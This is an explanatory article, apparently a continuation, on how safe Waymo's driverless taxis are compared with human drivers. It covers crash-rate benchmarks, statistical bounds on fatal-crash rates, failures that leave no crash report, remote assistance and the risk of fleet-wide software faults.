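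The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an adjustment for injuries not reported to the police, but that raises it by a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because Waymo gives extra weight to the streets its cars use, while the IIHS figure covers a region that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars had an injury crash rate 90% lower than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% lower by the other.

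About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. This explains part of the reduction in injuries but not the similar reduction in airbag deployments, because airbags also deploy in empty Waymos.

Driving without passengers also reduces the benefit per trip. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If every mile with a passenger requires another without one, an 82% reduction per mile driven becomes 64% per passenger mile. The 64% figure is right for someone who would otherwise have driven their own car, but less so for someone who would have taken a taxi, because human taxi drivers also cover many miles without a passenger.

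### Head-on crashes and mistakes by other drivers

The reductions vary greatly with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 12 junction crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 241 expected at the human rate, and no single-vehicle crashes of that severity, compared with 54 expected. But they had 9 head-on crashes of that severity, compared with 13 expected. With numbers this small, the true rate of head-on crashes could be anywhere from two-thirds lower than the human rate to 30% higher.

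The head-on figures include crashes that another driver caused by crossing the centre line, and even a perfect driver could not always avoid these. These figures are still the most relevant statistics for wrong-way driving, and they don't yet show that Waymo's cars do better than people.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 reports of crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In four, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane. Waymo's mistakes nearly always involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In one case, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car stopped with a wheel on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. The car needed to move in this case, whereas staying still would have prevented the dragging in the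 Cruise crash.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Without comparable figures from its competitors, outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but Tesla redacts the descriptions of what happened. Zoox reported five injury crashes between August and mid-March, some with a test driver on board. These counts don't establish which company is safer, because the companies' mileages and the role of their safety drivers differ.

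Because mileage data is missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types. The comparison can show, for example, that junction crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. It doesn't measure how often the cars crash, since one type's share can fall just because other types have become more common.

Baidu's Apollo Go, the closest to Waymo in experience, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about crashes and other problems with self-driving cars.

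### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a long record without any may prove little. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

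Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 3 divided by 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's true rate could therefore have been nearly three times the human rate.

The national death rate is lower than the local rate, at about 1.1 per 100 million miles (36,640 US road deaths in 2025 divided by roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving a year). The local rate is the better match for Waymo because the national rate includes freeways and counts deaths rather than each vehicle in a fatal crash. The table gives the mileage at which the upper bound falls below each rate.

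| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to beat the local rate | Miles needed to beat the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 million | 270 million |
| 1 | 220 million | 430 million |
| 2 | 290 million | 570 million |
| 3 | 350 million | 700 million |

Waymo cars have now been involved in fatal crashes. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and died. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's figures cover neither Dallas nor August 2026. Neither description suggests that the Waymo was to blame, but the rate for human drivers also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

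Driving 271 million miles would be just enough to beat the local fatal-crash rate if there were one fatal crash, but not if there were two. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference.

The smaller the difference in safety between self-driving cars and human drivers, the more miles it takes to detect. If the cars' rate of fatal crashes is 80% below the local human rate, 140 million miles gives about an even chance of showing that they are safer. The same chance requires about 480 million miles if the rate is 50% below, and about 3 billion if it is 20% below. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would need almost ten years to drive 3 billion miles.

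### Mistakes that produce no crash report

Waymo reported no collisions from the autumn closed-lane entries, and its cars hit nobody when one passed a school bus and another blocked an ambulance in Austin. Crash counts exclude these events, so Waymo's comparison would stay the same however often they happened. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, the death would not normally count as a road death either.

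Even a serious crash can be missing from the comparison. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive round the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

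Waymo reported that crash to NHTSA, but its comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Police records also leave out human-driven cars that nothing touched, so the same exclusion applies to both sides. But self-driving cars that stop in unexpected places may cause more of these crashes than human drivers do, and the comparison would not show this.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that incident reports are useful for monitoring safety events but a weak basis for judging how safe a system is. Accounting for mileage helps, but the result still depends on the benchmark, the place and the operating conditions. Measuring how well Waymo's cars obey police, for example, would require the company to publish how many officers its cars met and how many they obeyed.

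### What the record covers

Waymo's crash rate reflects the combined performance of its cars and remote staff. The company says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The figures therefore cannot show how often the cars would crash without that help, or with fewer remote staff per car.

The record also covers only the conditions Waymo has chosen. The five areas get little snow. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so it provides no evidence about the roads from which California barred the company.

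The figures combine every software version since the driverless service began, so they could hide the effect of a bad update. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would expect about four injury crashes a week, and a doubling would probably be noticeable within a month or two. It would expect a crash with a serious injury or death only about once every 15 weeks, so if an update doubled that rate, the increase could take a year or more to detect.

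### When one fault affects many cars

At the start of April 2026, Apollo Go's taxis stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that this seemed to cause several crashes. Cars that share software or a network connection can fail together, as the clusters of closed-lane entries also suggest.

This breaks the 3/n rule's assumption of independence. If 4,500 cars run the same faulty release, their combined miles are little more than one test of whether that release has a hidden fault. Years of service or the number of major releases therefore measure experience better than miles do. Waymo has offered public driverless rides since 2020. Six years without a fleet-wide fault that injured many people are compatible with a yearly probability of such a fault of up to 39%, because the chance of six years without one would still be $(1 - 0.39)^6$, or about 5%. The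 true probability is probably far lower, but the mileage alone cannot show that.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct a mistake in every car within days or take the whole fleet off the road. Installing an update on a few cars first limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, but not from those that appear only in rare situations, such as a citywide power cut.

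### How much weight to give the average

People who trust the crash record argue that a large, measured gain in safety outweighs a few strange failures. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that self-driving cars should be judged on millions of miles of data, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video". Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that waiting for a nearly perfect system would lead to more deaths than deploying one that drives somewhat better than people.

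Waymo's figures strongly support this argument. At its current mileage, its fleet would avoid about 63 crashes with serious injury or death a year. A fault shared across the fleet that occurred once a decade would have to cause about 630 such crashes, or one for every seven cars, to cancel out that gain. Mistakes that leave no crash report would have to do comparable harm without anyone noticing. Both seem unlikely if Waymo's benchmark is roughly right.

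The opposing argument is that a low average crash rate does not limit the harm from events too rare to have appeared in the data. The long-tail estimates suggest that new kinds of failure will keep turning up. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, also caution that crashing less often than people is not enough to make a deployment safe. Their human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver. The people at risk from rare failures are often road workers, patients waiting for an ambulance or children getting off a bus, who gain little from a taxi passenger's safer ride.

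Regulators can usually restrict part of Waymo's service without stopping all of it. California's ban covers only freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes, so it doesn't affect the driving for which the company has measured a safety gain.
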